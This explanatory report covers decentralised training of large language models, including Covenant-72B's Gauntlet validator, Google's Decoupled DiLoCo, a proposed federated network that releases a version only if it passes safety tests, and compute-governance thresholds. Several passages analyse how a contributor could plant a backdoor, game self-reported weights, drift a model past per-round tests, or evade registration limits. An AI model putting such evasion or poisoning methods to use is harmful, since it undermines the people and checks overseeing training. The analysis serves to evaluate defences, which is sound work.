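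Step 5 is meant to catch peers that copy others' work. Suppose the model's loss is 2.500. Peer A's contribution lowers it to 2.490 on A's assigned text and to 2.493 on other text, because A trained on its assigned text. Peer B submits a copy of A's work, which has no such advantage on B's assigned text. The copy may lower the loss to 2.493 there and to 2.492 on other text, which gives B a negative score. In any one round, a copy could also score positive by chance. The running ranking is therefore important, because an honest peer should score positive far more often than a copier.

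Before averaging, the system scales each contribution relative to the median length, so a peer cannot gain influence by multiplying its numbers. This works much like norm bounding.

The scores also determine how much participants are paid. CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*, a German-language introduction to the network, explains that Bittensor has more than 128 "subnets", each devoted to one kind of AI task. Validators rate the participants in a subnet, and an algorithm combines the ratings to set how much of the network's currency, TAO, each participant receives. Covenant-72B ran on Subnet 3. The organisers set the incentives to keep slightly more peers active than the run could use, so a replacement was ready whenever one dropped out.

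On average, 24.4 peers submitted work in each round, and the validator left out 7.5 of them. Some were left out because a round had room for only 20 contributions. But the average round used just 16.9, which suggests that others failed the checks. Lidin and colleagues do not separate rejections for copying, faults and poor work, so readers cannot tell from their figures how often anyone tried to cheat.

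The Covenant-72B paper also reports no test with deliberate attackers. Gauntlet rewards contributions that make the model better at predicting ordinary text, but a contribution can do that and also plant a backdoor. The validator assigns text to each peer but cannot confirm that the peer trained on nothing else. In an average round, each selected peer had about 6 per cent of the total weight, and a well-ranked peer could contribute for weeks. The run shows that scoring and payment can keep large-scale training going among strangers, but it is much weaker evidence that such training is safe from a patient attacker who does good work most of the time.

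### How the model performed

Lidin and colleagues compared the pre-trained model with K2 and Llama 2, two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. They also tested two smaller models, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, which approved participants had trained over the internet. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers on seven multiple-choice tests, in which the questions included no worked examples.

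| | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, billions | 72 | 65 | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| Training tokens, trillions | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 71.8 | 55.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
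| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 | 35.2 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 | 57.0 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 | 24.2 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three tests and Llama 2 on two. It scored much higher than the two other models trained over the internet on most tests, but it was much larger than either.

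Covenant-72B took the lead on MMLU only at the end of training. After the main phase, the peers trained on another 14.2 billion tokens of selected material, more than a quarter of it instructions and answers. This raised the MMLU score from 62.5, which was below both K2 and Llama 2, to 67.1. The choice of data therefore accounts for the lead at least as much as the training method does.

For the same reason, the comparison cannot show how much quality the model lost by being trained over the internet. Measuring that would require a second model with the same design and data, trained in one place. The results do rule out a severe loss. They give little indication of how the model compares with today's best, because Llama 2 dates from 2023.

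Covenant AI then fine-tuned the model outside the network, on another 14.8 billion tokens, to make a chatbot. The chatbot scored 64.7 per cent on following precise instructions, compared with 45.5 for the chat version of K2 and 40.7 for that of Llama 2. On school mathematics problems it scored 63.9 per cent, well behind K2's 79.0. None of the reported benchmarks measures whether it refuses harmful requests, which matters because the weights are public and further fine-tuning can weaken any refusals it does make.

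0G Labs (2026) claims in a press release to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, which would challenge Covenant-72B's claim to be the largest run of its kind. The company says it trained the model over ordinary connections, using technology it developed with China Mobile. It also announced that it was training the model again in public and would release the new version's weights. It does not say in the release that strangers could take part in the original run, as they could in Covenant-72B's, and their participation is the more unusual feature of Covenant-72B.

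### Failing machines and dishonest ones

In April 2026, Google presented a version of DiLoCo that addresses another source of unreliability, failures in its own hardware. If each chip fails once a year on average, a chip fails every 13 seconds in a system with 2.4 million of them. Each failure can stop the whole system if all the chips have to advance together.

Decoupled DiLoCo divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. A central program, the syncer, collects one part of the model at a time from the learners. It waits until a minimum number have sent it, waits a little longer if there is time, and then updates that part without the remaining learners. A learner that has failed rejoins later and picks up the parts it missed.

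The syncer gives each learner this weight:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken)

A learner that processes 100 units of text in 10 steps averages 10 units per step, so its weight is 100 × 10 = 1,000. One that processes 50 units in 5 steps has the same average and gets 50 × 10 = 500. One that takes 10 steps to process 50 units, perhaps because some of its chips are down, averages 5 units per step and gets 50 × 5 = 250.

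*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports simulations of the working time lost to such failures. The first row below describes a conventional system that reorganises itself after a failure and then continues on its remaining chips.

| Learners | Useful work, 150,000 chips | Useful work, 2.4 million chips | Time in which some training continues, 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
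| 1 | 88% | 40% | 42% |
| 4 | 96% | 73% | 99% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% | 99% |

The largest system in the table was only simulated. Google ran its actual training experiments on thousands of chips and imitated the failures by reducing the amount of data per step.

None of this would keep out a dishonest peer. The syncer relies on each learner to report its own tokens and steps, which is reasonable if one company owns all the learners. But a stranger who claimed ten times as many tokens for the same number of steps would get a hundred times the weight. Gauntlet instead measures how a contribution affects the model and ignores the peer's own account of its effort. This requires somebody to run the measurements in every round, whereas Google only has to count tokens and steps.

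### Accepting a version only if it passes safety tests

Gauntlet decides which contributions enter the model but does not check whether the resulting model is safe. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (Onobhayedo and Oamen, 2025) proposes a network in which each new version must pass such a check. The network is designed for phones rather than servers, and the training data are again private. People who want the model pay a fraction of a cent per round into an account that neither they nor the network's operators can access until the round is over.

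Each round lasts about two hours. The phones train small adapters for 90 minutes and send them in under secure aggregation. A committee of computers combines them and tests the new version for toxic language, leaks of personal data and unfair treatment of groups. If the new version stays within the limit on every test, the network releases it. The contributors then receive 70 per cent of the money collected, the committee 20 per cent and a common fund 10 per cent. If the new version fails any test, the payers get their money back, the contributors earn nothing, and the network publishes which tests failed and by how much.

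Nobody can relax the limits after seeing a bad result, because a rule change takes effect at least five rounds after someone proposes it. The record of each round includes the rules that applied. This addresses a weakness of most federations, in which the coordinator's operator can change the release standard at any time.

The network does not exist yet. Onobhayedo and Oamen call their work a design and derive its costs from published figures for similar components. They also cite a 2024 survey which found that fewer than five systems combining blockchains with federated learning had gone from proof of concept to sustained use at a meaningful scale.

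Such tests would miss several kinds of harm. Each uses 50 to 500 prompts, and a model with a backdoor would pass unless one of them contained the trigger. A model that refused all questions about a political party would produce no toxic language about it. Outsiders are supposed to be able to repeat the tests, so attackers could probably study them too.

The paper acknowledges that slow change is also a problem. As in the hospital network, losses small enough to pass each test can add up. With 12 rounds a day, an attacker could do as much damage in one day as in a year of the hospitals' monthly versions. A second limit, measured against the original model, would help here too.

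The payments may also have unintended effects. The committee earns its fee only if the version passes, so its members lose money if they honestly fail it, although Onobhayedo and Oamen argue that passing a bad version makes no economic sense for them. The design sets penalties for false proofs of aggregation, for selective handling of contributors who drop out and for failing to complete a round, but lists none for a false safety result. Auditors can repeat the tests and file a challenge, but this protection would depend largely on whether anyone does so before people start using the model. A saboteur could also exploit the refund by pushing one test over its limit, which would cancel the pay of up to 10,000 honest contributors.

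### Covenant-72B and the limits on computing power

Some laws and proposals decide which models need oversight by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which gives:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

Rahman (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches the same figure in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Rahman lists the limits in current laws and in a treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025.

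| Rule | Limit in operations | Covenant-72B relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed treaty: training allowed but monitored | from 10²² | 48 times as large |
| Proposed treaty: ban on pre-training | above 10²⁴ | about half |
| EU AI Act: safety evaluations and adversarial testing | above 10²⁵ | about one twentieth |
| California's SB 53: transparency and incident reports | above 10²⁶ | about one two-hundredth |

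Covenant-72B used too little computing power to trigger these duties under present law. Under the proposed treaty, it would have been legal but monitored. The treaty would also require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's older H100 processors. By Rahman's chip figures, eight B200s are probably just above that limit, so the peers would have had to register theirs.

The treaty's registration rule is based on the assumption that nobody can train a very large model without a large cluster that the authorities can find. Rahman concludes that this assumption no longer holds, because a determined and well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed training limit by using clusters that are each too small to need registration. But he thinks the authorities could make such training detectable again by tracking chips and the memory attached to them, protecting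 whistleblowers, carrying out inspections and doing ordinary intelligence work.

The first objections to this conclusion concern cost and scale, and many come from Rahman's own caveats. He estimates that distributed training over a typical fast household connection costs about three times as much as training in one place, and he accepts that developers have no economic reason to pay this today. He extrapolates his efficiency figures from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model being trained to models 10 to 300 times as large, with up to 250 times as many copies. Real systems could be less efficient than he projects. They would also have to stay secret for months or years as more people learned about them.

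Covenant-72B partly supports Rahman's conclusion. It shows that DiLoCo-style training works at 72 billion parameters, well beyond the experiments behind his efficiency figures, and he reports that the run exceeded several of his model's cautious assumptions. But the run used only about one twentieth of the computation at which the EU's limit applies, and at most 20 contributions per round. Rahman also took his model's compression setting from this run, whose reported communication time does not fit its stated connection speeds. The claim that distributed training can pass 10²⁴ operations is therefore fairly strong, but the claim about 10²⁶ is mostly extrapolation, as he acknowledges.

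Lidin and colleagues see the same development as a benefit, because training without a large data centre lets more people build large models and makes them less dependent on the few companies that can afford such a centre. The two views are factually compatible, since a method that makes participation easier for a university also makes it easier for someone avoiding the law. An open run like Covenant's is hard to hide, however, because its peers registered on a public blockchain, stored their contributions where everyone could read them and announced the result. Regulators would have less trouble detecting such a run than deciding whom to hold responsible for it.

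### Who could stop such a run

Covenant AI is the obvious candidate for provider under the AI Act's definition, because it developed the model and published it under its own name. Strangers supplied the processors, but Covenant AI chose the design, the training text and the fine-tuning data, and it changed the learning schedule mid-run when fewer peers took part than planned. An authority that wanted to end the training could have started with the company, since the peers relied on it for prepared text.

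Even so, an order to Covenant AI might not have stopped the run. Every peer had a complete copy of the current model, so a group of them could in principle have continued training with their own text and validator. Cloudflare stored all the contributions and could have interrupted the run by closing the accounts, but the peers could have rented storage elsewhere.

Payment is probably a stronger lever, because few people would lend out eight expensive processors for three months without it. Covenant AI and Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, disagree about who controls the payments. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI announced its departure from Bittensor on 9 April 2026, saying that Steeves held effective control over the network. The company accused him of suspending payments to its subnets, among other things. Steeves replied the next day that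 he could not suspend these payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations.

Training had finished by then, so the dispute did not test whether a run would survive the loss of its payments. It does show that training can be open to participants while control of the underlying network is concentrated. According to CVJ.CH, approved operators confirm entries on the blockchain, under the control of the Opentensor Foundation. If so, the foundation could presumably block a subnet regardless of what Steeves can do on his own.

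Onobhayedo and Oamen propose a network whose written rules would let operators halt the admission of contributors or the publication of models in an emergency. Each halt would expire after at most 72 hours. For the first 500 rounds, any three of five operators could control the rules. After 2,000 rounds, control would pass to a vote weighted by how much money participants had committed. The time limit prevents a few operators from freezing the network indefinitely, but it also means that a lasting halt would require winning a vote, even if a court had ordered the halt.

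All these measures work only before release. Covenant AI published the finished model, the chatbot and intermediate versions under the Apache License, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute them. Neither Covenant AI nor a regulator can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, whereas Google can replace a keyboard model on its users' phones and a hospital can go back to last month's version of its model.
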